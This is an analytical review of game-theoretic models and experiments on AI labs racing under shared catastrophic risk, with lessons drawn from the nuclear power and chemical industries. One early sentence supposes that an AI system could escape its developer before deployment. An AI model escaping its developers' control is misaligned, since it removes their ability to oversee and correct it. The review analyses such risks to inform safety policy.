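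Transparency about internal models can therefore make restraint possible where a promise alone would not. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators from an independent testing organisation such as METR could work inside the labs and report internal progress before deployment. Their model probably understates the value of such reports because it assumes that a system creates no danger until the firm deploys it, even though the system could escape or be stolen before then.

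### Doubts about whether a rival will stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can stop racing but never restart. The danger ends when both have stopped. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, no threat of punishment is needed to make them stop. At some point the technology becomes dangerous enough that a firm left racing alone would choose to stop, so either firm can stop first and expect its rival to follow.

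This reasoning weakens if news travels slowly or if a firm suspects that its rival will never stop, however dangerous the technology becomes. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy". Suppose the discount rate is 10 percent a year, the hazard of racing is 10 percent, *α* is 8 percent and *β* is 4 percent. If news of a stop takes an average of one year to arrive, both firms race forever in every equilibrium unless each thinks there is at least a 44 percent chance that the other is rational.

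Learning sooner what a rival is doing usually helps firms cooperate, but it can also destroy an agreement. Two firms might agree to stop racing on the same day, but each can instead keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. The sooner that proof would arrive, the less a firm loses by waiting for it, and if both firms wait, neither stops.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with an extremely dangerous technology. If their rates are annual, it has a 63 percent chance of causing a disaster within a year. In their example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. If news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average, stopping together is one possible equilibrium. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, racing is the only equilibrium. If it takes less than seven months, a firm may gain by stopping first. A modest improvement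 in monitoring could therefore make an agreement harder to reach, although a large one would help.

A greater hazard can also prolong a race if the danger continues after the firms stop. In that case, a firm stops only when the proportional gain in profit from further progress is no more than *λ*′/(*r* + *λ*), where *λ*′ is the amount that further progress adds to the hazard. Suppose a year of progress would raise profit by 10 percent and the hazard by two percentage points, and the discount rate is 10 percent. If the existing hazard is 2 percent a year, the threshold is about 17 percent and the firm stops. If the existing hazard is 30 percent, the threshold is only 5 percent and the firm continues, because it has less expected future profit to lose. Reducing the risk from existing models could therefore give firms more reason to avoid building riskier ones.

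### Voluntary commitments in evolutionary models

The models so far assume that firms work out their best strategy. In evolutionary game theory, players tend to copy whoever is doing well, and the modeller works out which strategies spread. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to repeated races between pairs of developers. A developer can work safely, or work faster but unsafely and risk losing everything it has won in a disaster.

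Suppose the unsafe method is 1.5 times as fast and payoffs are measured as the prize per unit of time, so finishing sooner is worth more. Ignoring the much smaller costs of safety, two safe developers get 50 each, and two unsafe ones get 75 each if nothing goes wrong. An unsafe developer facing a safe one gets 150 if nothing goes wrong, and the safe one gets nothing.

If the risk of disaster is 20 percent, two unsafe developers expect 60 each, more than if both were safe. At 40 percent, they expect 45 each, less than if both were safe, but a developer that is unsafe alone expects 90. Developers are better off taking the risk when it is below 33 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, they would be better off if they were all safe, but unsafe conduct spreads. Above 78 percent, safe conduct spreads without enforcement.

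Han and colleagues first allow players to punish anyone who acts unsafely by slowing them down. When punishment is effective and sets the punisher back only a little, it also suppresses unsafe work when the risk is below 33 percent. This can leave developers worse off: at a risk of 20 percent, those who switch to safe work get a payoff of 50 instead of 60. A regulator could avoid this mistake if it knew the risk in advance, but the risks of a new technology may become clear only after people have adopted it, when it is hard to control.

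The alternative is a voluntary commitment that takes effect only if both developers agree. A developer that commits and then cheats is punished, while one that openly refuses is not. In much of the middle range, the most successful strategy is to commit, work safely with anyone else who commits, punish those who cheat and race against those who refuse. At a risk of 40 percent, a developer that refuses meets a racing rival and has an expected payoff of 45, while two that commit get 50 each, less any cost of making the commitment. At a risk of 20 percent, developers refuse openly and take the risk.

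Effective punishment is essential. In one version, punishment lowers the punisher's speed from 1 to 0.7 and the cheat's from 1.5 to 0.5, so the cheat is now slower. If punishment instead lowers both speeds by 1, the punisher stops and the cheat still wins. Han and colleagues find that some cheats survive in this case. They get similar overall results when an outside institution, such as the European Union, punishes cheats instead.

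The case against regulating everyone rests on the model's assumption that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. A shared catastrophe would also ruin the developers that had committed to safety, so openly refusing to commit would no longer be harmless. Han and colleagues also count only the developers' own payoffs when judging which development is worthwhile. If outsiders could be hurt, unsafe work would be worthwhile only at lower risks, and perhaps never. The model therefore supports enforceable pledges more strongly than it supports letting firms opt out of safety rules. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) combines an evolutionary model with a test on human players.

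### What the models leave out

Most of these results are for two firms, fewer than there are frontier labs. In the four-firm example, each racer adds its own danger, so a race among more firms is a stronger threat, and the required *δ* falls from 0.43 with two firms to 0.27 with four and 0.20 with six. But with more firms, an agreement that needs all of them is also more likely to include one that won't keep it. If each firm has a 90 percent chance of being patient enough, the chance that all of them are is 81 percent with two firms and 53 percent with six. In Gan's model, where labs choose their speed once, adding firms also makes each lab race harder.

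Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know the hazard. Suppose that in their threshold model, with the numbers above, the true hazard is 3 percent a year but one firm believes it is 1 percent. That firm values racing at 14.3 and pacing at 12.5, so it races, and the better-informed firm has to respond to a rival it cannot deter. Shared evidence about risk could therefore matter as much as inspections.

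The threat of a future race does not deter a newcomer that is willing to race anyway. Its possible arrival also weakens the agreement among existing firms. If there is a 50% chance each period that a newcomer will start a race that nobody can stop, the *δ* that the four firms need to keep cooperating rises from 0.27 to 0.55. Young's model includes new developers arriving at random, but its condition for cooperation leaves them out.

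*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all races and neglecting the social context of AI development. A lab's executives, investors and employees can have different aims. Suppose the chief executive values next period's results at 95 percent of today's but has only a 70 percent chance of still being in the job then. If the executive cares only about results while in office, *δ* is again about 0.67. That is high enough to sustain restraint if rivals notice a breach immediately, but not if they take four periods. Investors who plan to sell their shares soon may be just as impatient. Employees could help sustain restraint, since those who object to a secret breach can refuse to work on it or tell outsiders, which would let rivals respond sooner.

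## Experiments on groups facing a common loss

People do not always behave like the firms in a model. Some keep a promise at their own expense, and others turn down a profitable deal because a rival would gain more from it. Experimenters can study this behavior by giving small groups real money and having them face a loss they can avoid only by acting together.

### The collective-risk game

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment in which groups of six students faced a common loss. Each student started with €40 and paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, the students kept whatever they had left, and the experimenters spent the fund on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, the risk of losing everything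 they had left was 90 percent for some groups, 50 percent for others and 10 percent for the rest.

Each player's fair share of the target is €20. The table compares what a player can expect to take home if everyone pays that share and if nobody pays anything.

| Risk of loss if the group misses the target | Everyone pays a fair share | Nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
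| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The groups that faced a 10 percent risk had good reason to let the fund fail, since they could expect to keep more money by paying nothing. At 50 percent, paying into the fund and paying nothing had the same expected value. Only the groups with a 90 percent risk clearly needed to fill the fund, which made their version an assurance game, and only half of them succeeded. With only ten groups at each risk level, the true success rate at 90 percent could be anywhere from about a fifth to four-fifths.

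Later experiments varied the players' resources and let them communicate. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the 90 percent version and compared it with groups whose members started with between €20 and €60. The poorer members contributed more than their fair share. Olson had described the opposite, small members exploiting large ones, so it is hard to predict whether the richest labs would pay most for safety. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups did better when members could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. Committed free riders ignored these messages, but cooperative players coped better when the group fell behind.

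### A threshold that nobody can locate

Players in the collective-risk game know exactly how much they must pay to be safe, but AI labs don't know how fast they can safely move. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested how much this kind of uncertainty matters, using 400 students in groups of ten.

Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips, of which ten cost €0.10 each and ten cost €1.00 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. In the basic version, each student lost €15 if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips. Before choosing, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but they were free to ignore both.

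In other versions, the students did not know the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, or did not know the threshold, which could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. A computerised spinning wheel set the unknown amounts after everyone had contributed.

| What the students did not know | Average pledged by a group | Average contributed by a group | Groups that avoided the loss |
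|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 147 chips | 151 chips | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 144 chips | 156 chips | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 158 chips | 77 chips | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 155 chips | 80 chips | 0 of 10 |

To see why the size of the loss made so little difference, suppose nine players contribute 15 chips each. The tenth can reach the threshold and avoid losing €15 by spending €6 on 15 chips, which pay back €0.75. That leaves the tenth player €9.75 better off than contributing nothing, and contributing would still be worthwhile if the loss turned out to be only €10.

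When the threshold is unknown, no last contribution decides whether the group avoids the loss. Between 100 and 200 chips, each additional chip lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to its buyer, who also receives the €0.05 that every chip pays each player. The chip is worth €2.00 to the ten players together, but nobody who cares only about their own money would spend €1.00 on it. If everyone stops after their ten cheap chips, the group has 100 chips and is still certain to suffer the loss. Even a cheap chip then costs its buyer more than it returns, so self-interested players end up contributing nothing.

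The four-firm example has the same structure, with each firm adding a small part of the risk. If all the danger instead came from one known step, such as training a model above a certain size, each firm would have a strong reason to stop just short of it.

The students contributed more than pure self-interest predicts, but not enough to avoid the loss. Only four of the 20 groups with an unknown threshold contributed more than 100 chips. This reduced their chance of the loss to between 80 and 93 percent, and all four still incurred it when the wheel was spun.

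Pledges also became much less reliable when the students did not know the threshold. When they knew it, 98 percent contributed at least as much as they had pledged, and the two groups that failed did so because one member in each fell far short. When they did not know it, between 75 and 82 percent gave less than they had pledged. They also proposed an average group target of about 166 chips, though the best target was 200, partly because students thought a lower target would be more believable. The pledges were equally binding in both cases, but a known threshold gave people good reason to keep their word, and the others could see that they had this reason.

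Players don't have to know the threshold exactly to cooperate. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that players could cooperate if the uncertainty was below a certain level, but not above it. In the laboratory, players' behaviour changed sharply around that level. The payoffs in the first experiment put it at a range of roughly 15 chips. If the threshold lay in a range that wide, one more chip would cut the chance of the loss by almost seven percentage points, which would be worth €1.05 to its buyer, just enough to justify an expensive chip. With the actual range of 100 chips, one more chip was worth €0.20. Barrett told Climate Central that countries would need to reduce their uncertainty about the climate threshold almost to zero, which he considered impossible.

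Barrett (2012), in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, adds that even when the threshold is known, treaties typically achieve at most modest cuts in emissions if avoiding the disaster is only moderately worthwhile. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, players who face an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than players who face no threshold.

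These results are discouraging for AI. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can adjust their pace to a safety threshold because they know where it is, but no lab knows which level of AI capability would make a disaster likely. Research that narrowed the range of possible levels could help labs agree, even if it didn't make the technology safer.

Labs could agree on an artificial limit instead, such as a maximum amount of computing power for training. Everyone would know the limit, but going slightly over it would not trigger a disaster, so the signers would have to penalize violators themselves. Barrett and Dannenberg similarly suggest that countries use trade restrictions or shared technical standards rather than rely only on fear of the threshold.

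### Voting for a rule that binds

In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) studied whether players would create a body that could punish them. The players first decided whether to join an institution that made its members contribute fully to a common project. Those who joined then voted, and the institution formed only if they all agreed. Players who stayed outside could choose whether to contribute.

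Suppose four players have 20 each, and every unit contributed to the common project returns 0.4 to each of them. If they all keep their money, each ends with 20. If all four join the institution and contribute everything, each ends with 32. If only three join, the members end with 24 each and the outsider with 44. These figures leave out any cost of running the institution. The three members are better off than with no institution, so players who cared only about money would vote for it.

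In the experiment, players often created institutions, which increased contributions and earnings. But they were unwilling to start one that let an outsider free ride, even when its members would have gained. A player could in effect demand a minimum number of members by voting against any institution that left someone out.

In the earlier example, three of the four firms would gain by signing an agreement without the fourth. But if their executives react as these players did, they may prefer no agreement to one that rewards a rival for staying out. Refusing can also make strategic sense if the firms will negotiate again, because a firm that expects the others to refuse to sign without it must join to get any agreement.

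Players may also respond better to rules they have chosen. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, found that a rule increased cooperation more when players adopted it by vote than when a computer imposed it. This is some support for letting labs help write the rules they must follow.

Voting does not always help, though. In *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods* (2010), Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran had groups vote on a minimum size for a common project. The vote let people signal that they meant to contribute, but the effect was too weak to make the groups significantly better off.

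The institution that Kosfeld and his co-authors offered was also easier to trust than anything labs could set up. Labs would have to hire inspectors, agree on what counts as a breach and collect the penalties. Players might be less willing to vote for a system that sometimes missed cheats or punished honest members.

### A race between two companies

None of these games involves a race, in which a player gains by getting ahead of someone else. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran an experiment with one in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). They recruited people online, paired them and asked each to act for a company competing for technological supremacy.

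In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe move advanced the company by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately:

| Your move | Your payoff if the rival plays safe | Your payoff if the rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100, worth £2, and tied players shared it. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the proportion of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

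The main analysis covered 338 people and 2,888 decisions. The researchers preregistered two of their questions, writing down their predictions before they collected the data. They looked for the other patterns afterwards. These exploratory findings are less reliable, because searching a large data set can turn up patterns that arose by chance.

| Finding | Status |
|---|---|
| Players chose unsafe moves 56% of the time at both 60% and 90% maximum risk | Preregistered; the researchers had predicted less unsafe play at 90% |
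| Willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict unsafe play | Preregistered; the researchers had predicted a link |
| At 10% maximum risk, players chose unsafe moves 64% of the time | The researchers added this version after seeing earlier results |
| Players were more likely to play unsafe after their rival had done so | Exploratory |
| Players who were behind tended to play unsafe more often | Exploratory, with weak statistical support |
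| Players who began with an unsafe move tended to play unsafe later | Exploratory, with weak statistical support |

The first result does not show that people ignore danger, because the two versions differed less in actual risk than in maximum risk. A player faced the maximum risk only by choosing unsafe development in every round. Someone who did so 56 percent of the time faced a risk of about 34 percent in one version and 50 percent in the other. A little unsafe play also added little risk. In a nine-round race against a rival who always played safe, a single unsafe move was enough to win the whole prize, and even in the 90 percent version it carried only a 10 percent risk of a setback. The player's expected payoff was about 99, compared with 59 if both had played safe throughout.

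The higher rate in the 10 percent version is some evidence that risk matters, but the versions ran at different times with different mixes of players. South Africans made up 69 percent of the players in the 10 percent version, 23 percent in the 60 percent version and 43 percent in the 90 percent version. Once the analysis of later rounds controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

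The rival's last move was the strongest of the exploratory predictors. After a rival's unsafe move, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on which of the main statistical models is used. This fits theories in which firms respond to one another's speed. However, in a model that allowed some pairs to be generally less safe than others, the link was weaker and just short of statistical significance. Part of the pattern may therefore come from pairs in which both players favored unsafe moves, rather than from one player copying the other.

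The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the experiment's title implies. When both players had just played safe, being ahead was associated with less unsafe play, but the association was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. After a player's own unsafe move, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play.

A more basic reason not to apply these results to AI firms' shared risk of disaster is that unsafe players endangered only their own earnings. Only winners could suffer a setback, so being unsafe carried no risk for players who ended up losing. This gave players who were behind an extra reason to gamble, which they would not have if a trailing firm's accident could ruin everybody.

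The experiment is better evidence about how people behave when a rival gains by being less careful. Researchers could test whether a common loss would change that behaviour by running the same race with a single setback that wipes out both players' earnings.

### Language models in the same race

Researchers sometimes use AI language models as cheap substitutes for human participants. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with the people in the race experiment. Over the first five rounds, the people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time, while the models' rates ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The rates for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were 22 and 33 percent.

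A model could match the human average without playing like a person. GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe development 54 percent of the time, almost the same rate as the people. But the rival's last move, which best predicted a person's next move, was of little use for predicting GPT-5.4-nano's. The people also varied far more in how they played. Pham and colleagues used a computer program to look for common patterns of play and found eleven. All eleven occurred among the people, but only two occurred in Claude Opus 5's play.

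The models' choices also depended heavily on how the researchers described the company's executive. In the models they tested this way, changing the description from very cautious to very risk-seeking raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's own attitudes to risk made almost no difference to how they played. An experimenter could therefore make a group of simulated executives look careful or reckless by changing the description.

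It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent of the time. The seven may do better, but without the same test nobody can tell whether their cautious moves reflect strategy or confusion. The comparison is also exploratory, and the risk in it is private, as in the original experiment. For now, the comparison is a reason not to use models as stand-ins for company executives.

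### Role-playing exercises

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which people take the parts of companies and governments and argue their way through an imagined future. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what facilitators saw in 43 sessions of the game over four years. AI races destabilised the imagined world, and players found it hard to reconcile the interests of companies with those of countries. They repeatedly reached international agreements but had trouble making them hold. Unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

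Unlike participants who only choose between two buttons, players in these exercises can negotiate, form alliances and change their minds when a crisis occurs. They also argue with colleagues before deciding, as directors do. However, the people who ran the sessions also interpreted them, and the sessions had no comparison group that played under different rules. The designers decide how dangerous AI is in the game and how much a leader gains, so a race that ends badly may reflect their assumptions as much as the players' judgment. Role-playing is useful for discovering how an agreement might fail, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often that would happen.

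### How far players can stand for boards

All but one of the 20 related experiments that Barrett and Dannenberg list used students. Their own experiment gave each student a reserve of €20 so that nobody would lose their own money, and the online session with the race took about 20 minutes. By contrast, a board of directors has lawyers and technical staff, answers to investors, and may spend months on a decision worth billions of dollars. Experimenters also cannot ethically reproduce the fear of a real catastrophe.

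These differences matter most for the rates of success and failure. Half of Milinski's groups filled their fund at a 90 percent risk, but labs in the same position would not necessarily have an even chance of cooperating. Directors might do better than students because there are only three to six frontier labs, and their directors can talk for as long as they like and write contracts. They might also do worse, because a board under pressure from shareholders may be less generous than the students with an unknown threshold, who contributed almost 80 chips when it was in their self-interest to contribute none.

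Comparisons within an experiment are more useful. Barrett and Dannenberg randomly assigned students to versions with known and unknown thresholds, so the collapse in contributions very probably came from the uncertainty. That result should apply fairly well to boards, because a firm's finance department would also calculate that the last unit of safety costs the firm more than it saves. The refusal to let others free ride is harder to extrapolate, because it seems to come from a sense of fairness, and a professional negotiator might accept an unequal deal that made money.

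Players' attitudes to risk had no visible effect on their contributions in Barrett and Dannenberg's game, and did not predict unsafe play in the race either. If the same is true of company directors, replacing a bold board with a cautious one may achieve less than changing what each firm gains by speeding up.

These games also leave out the public. The players bear all of the loss from the risks they take, so their choices cannot show whether firms would agree to go fast together when most of the harm would fall on other people.

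## What happened in nuclear power and chemicals

Directors of nuclear and chemical companies have faced in practice the problem that these games simplify, because one company's accident can harm its competitors as well as the people living nearby. After major accidents, American companies in both industries wrote their own common safety rules. Inspectors and a powerful regulator backed the nuclear operators' rules, while the chemical companies at first only had to assess themselves.

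### Inspection by fellow operators

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Share prices fell across the electricity industry, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, approved no new ones until 2012. Nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) by the end of 1979. Its first chairman said the accident had made them realise that an event at any plant would affect all the others: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), a history of the institute, takes its title from this idea.

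According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, many utility managers before the accident saw a nuclear plant as no different from one that burned coal or gas. Executives concentrated on output and left the difficult daily work to others. INPO's system makes this harder. Its inspectors, some on loan from other operators, visit each plant, watch the staff work and rate the plant. INPO keeps its reports private but shows the ratings to the other operators' chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know about it. A poor rating can reportedly also raise the premium the plant pays to the operators' mutual insurer.

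If an operator still refuses to improve, INPO can turn to the NRC. According to King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, INPO had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

Observers disagree about how much this threat matters. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to the involvement of chief executives and harsh but private reviews, rather than to federal authority or penalties. King and Lenox report that Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Both accounts could be right. If operators believe the NRC will act, it rarely has to, and the pressure they notice day to day comes from their colleagues.

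### What the performance figures can show

A year after Three Mile Island, American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time. By 2010, according to Claims Journal, the industry's capacity factor (output as a share of what it could produce at full power all year) had been above 90 percent for three years. A reactor produces 50 percent more electricity at 90 percent than at 60 percent, so operators had a commercial reason to follow INPO's advice.

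But the capacity factor measures reliability, which only partly overlaps with safety. Many faults that endanger a reactor also shut it down, so preventing them improves both. A backup cooling pump that is never needed adds nothing to output, though, and an operator can raise output for a while by postponing maintenance.

INPO was only one of several influences on the industry. The NRC tightened its rules after the accident, engineers redesigned control rooms to make emergencies easier to manage, and many states later opened their electricity markets to competition, which gave owners more to gain from running their plants. Researchers can't separate INPO's effect by comparing members with non-members, because almost every operator joined at about the same time.

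Accident counts are little help in judging INPO's effect because serious accidents are rare. Suppose 100 reactors each have a one in 2,000 chance of a serious accident every year. The chance of no accidents in 20 years is 37 percent. If INPO halved the risk, that chance would rise to 61 percent, so 20 years without an accident would be unsurprising either way. Rees's history is good evidence that operators changed how they worked, but it doesn't show how far the risk fell.

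### Paying for another operator's accident

American nuclear operators also share the cost of one another's accidents, under a 1975 amendment to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. An operator that has an accident first draws on its own insurance. If the damage exceeds that coverage, every operator then pays a "retrospective premium" for each of its reactors. The law caps both this premium and the operators' total liability, so victims would depend on Congress for any compensation beyond that total.

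*Financial Insecurity*, a Synapse Energy Economics report from the early 2000s, describes how the total cover rose from $560 million to $9.3 billion. The higher figure was roughly $90 million for each of about 100 reactors. No accident has been expensive enough to trigger the shared charge.

Price-Anderson gives every operator a fairly weak reason to care about the worst-run plant in the country. The owner of a single reactor pays only about one percent of the shared bill, and a careful operator pays as much per reactor as a careless one. Operators already had to share accident costs, up to $5 million per reactor, when Three Mile Island happened, but they created INPO only after the accident. The system is therefore better evidence that competitors can jointly compensate victims than that sharing the bill will make them police one another.

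### Shared liability for AI labs

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes a similar arrangement for AI. If a frontier lab caused a disaster and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other labs would have to cover the rest. He bases this on the guaranty funds through which American insurers pay a failed insurer's claims.

Suppose each of the four firms in the earlier example has assets of 400, and one of them causes damage of 1,000 that leaves its rivals intact. At present the victims would receive 400. Under Friedman's proposal, if the other three firms were equally risky, each would add 200 and the victims would receive the full 1,000. If speeding up raised a firm's chance of causing this disaster by one percentage point, it would also raise each rival's expected costs by 2.

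Friedman argues that labs would then have a reason to watch one another. They might agree on outside audits, share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI models, or form a mutual insurer that charges careful members less. Many large American law firms have formed such insurers despite competing for clients. The law would let labs choose their methods because they know more about their technology than regulators do and can respond faster. It could also exempt their safety agreements from antitrust rules.

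The proposal does not directly change the incentives of the firm that speeds up, which can still lose only its 400. Any new restraint has to come from its rivals. Together they would gain 6 by stopping it, but each could free ride on the others' monitoring. They would also need a way to punish a lab that ignored them. Nuclear operators could ultimately rely on the NRC for this, and a liability law for AI would have to give labs a comparable power. It might do so by letting their mutual insurer refuse cover to a reckless lab and making cover a condition of operating.

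Sharing costs can also encourage recklessness, because a firm takes more risks when others will pay for them. Friedman's main safeguard is that the other labs pay nothing until the responsible lab has used up its own money, so that lab still has as much to lose as it does now. But he would consider rescuing a lab, perhaps with a loan, if its failure might pass its staff and technology to less careful owners. He adds that labs have more reason to monitor their rivals if they expect them to become more reckless.

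Under his method of dividing the bill, more dangerous labs would pay more towards a rival's disaster, but the measures of danger he suggests, such as computing power, the number of parameters in a lab's models and revenue from AI, mostly reflect size. A lab that doubled its safety testing would owe the same amount. Ratings from independent inspectors would reward care more directly, as INPO's ratings do.

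The scheme suits disasters that bankrupt one lab and leave the others solvent. After a shared catastrophe, the others might have nothing left to pay with. Friedman also acknowledges that shared liability has little effect unless courts hold the first lab liable.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. A vice president of Dow Chemical later said companies had learned from the disaster that even the best safety record in the world would not protect them from another company's accident. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the American public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent.

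Jennifer Nash compared trade associations' environmental codes and found that the codes emerged only in industries that people distrust or consider inherently unsafe. The chemical industry was one of these. In October 1989 its main American association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a programme named Responsible Care, in which every member had to take part. Its six codes contained more than 100 practices, on matters from emergency planning to pollution.

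The codes specified which activities companies had to carry out, but not what results they had to achieve. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could do this by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law limited its power to penalise members, and although it could expel them, it had not expelled any for breaking the codes when King and Lenox wrote.

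### Members' pollution

King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They used the plants' mandatory reports of toxic releases and gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. A pound of the most dangerous ones counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then calculated each plant's relative emissions as

*RE* = *E* − *E*\*,

where *E* is the plant's weighted emissions and *E*\* is what they would expect from a plant with its number of employees and type of product.

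Dirtier firms were more likely to be members, and members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than other firms. The difference in speed was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm. They found no sign that it helped. Across the whole industry, weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while other firms began to improve faster.

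Such comparisons are difficult because firms that find it hard to clean up may join for advice or good publicity, which would make a useful programme look ineffective. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this in data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, illustrates one of their methods with Dow Chemical. If local pressure over a plant in New Jersey leads Dow to join, its plant in Louisiana also comes under the programme. That pressure should not directly affect pollution in Louisiana, so a change there probably comes from membership.

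In that earlier version, which covered 2,735 plants, membership did not reduce pollution per employee. In some of the calculations, members' air pollution was 7 to 9 percent higher than that of comparable non-members, while the average plant was reducing its own by about 6 percent a year. So the main criticism of King and Lenox's result, that difficult cases chose to join, does not account for the programme's poor results.

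### Members' accidents

In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) asked whether the programme did better at preventing accidents. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, at 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Their presentation, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, reports that members' plants had 1.59 such accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants.

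The result reversed after they corrected for selection. Some firms emitted mainly pollutants that a separate law already required them to cut, so joining Responsible Care cost them little extra. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran assumed that this affected whether a firm joined but not how often its plants had accidents. For members' plants, they estimated the following numbers of accidents per 100 plants a year:

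| Type of accident | Without the programme | With the programme | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | 2.99 |
| Accidents involving process safety or the programme's codes | 6.70 | 0.95 | 5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

There are good reasons to doubt that the reduction in all serious accidents was as large as the estimated 69 percent. The estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a weaker standard than researchers usually require, and the reduction in fatal accidents is not significant. The estimate of accidents without the programme is also higher in the second row than in the first, which is impossible because the second row counts a subset of the first row's accidents. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched members' plants with similar plants elsewhere, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.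 Given the number of accidents members actually had, that would still be a fall of almost 30 percent, although matching cannot correct for differences that the data leave out.

Members therefore seem to have done better on accidents than on pollution. This is to be expected of self-interested firms, because an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, whereas most of the harm from pollution falls on others. The smaller estimate implies about seven fewer accidents a year at members' plants. At $26 million in property damage each, this would save about $180 million a year.

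But accidents and pollution also differ in how much they cost to reduce. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that firms can prevent accidents partly by having managers pay closer attention, while reducing pollution often requires expensive new equipment. Members might have cut pollution too if it had cost as little. The two results therefore fit the theory that firms mainly protect their private stake, but they don't show that this was the only cause.

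### Whether one firm's accident hurt the others

Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, studied the reputation that chemical firms share. They examined 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal, and measured how far the share prices of other firms with chemical operations moved from their expected level over the next five days. Their sample had 735 firms.

Before Bhopal, an accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent on average. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the average loss was about 1.1 percent. After the programme began, it was negligible. Barnett and King checked whether investors had forgotten about Bhopal, but the time since the disaster did not explain the smaller losses. Their study covers one industry and one programme, so some other change around 1990 could have contributed.

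Losses fell mainly for accidents at members' plants. Non-members benefited as much as members did, so they could free ride on the programme. Barnett and King think members reassured people by being open about their plants and coordinating their response to emergencies. Member companies gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising.

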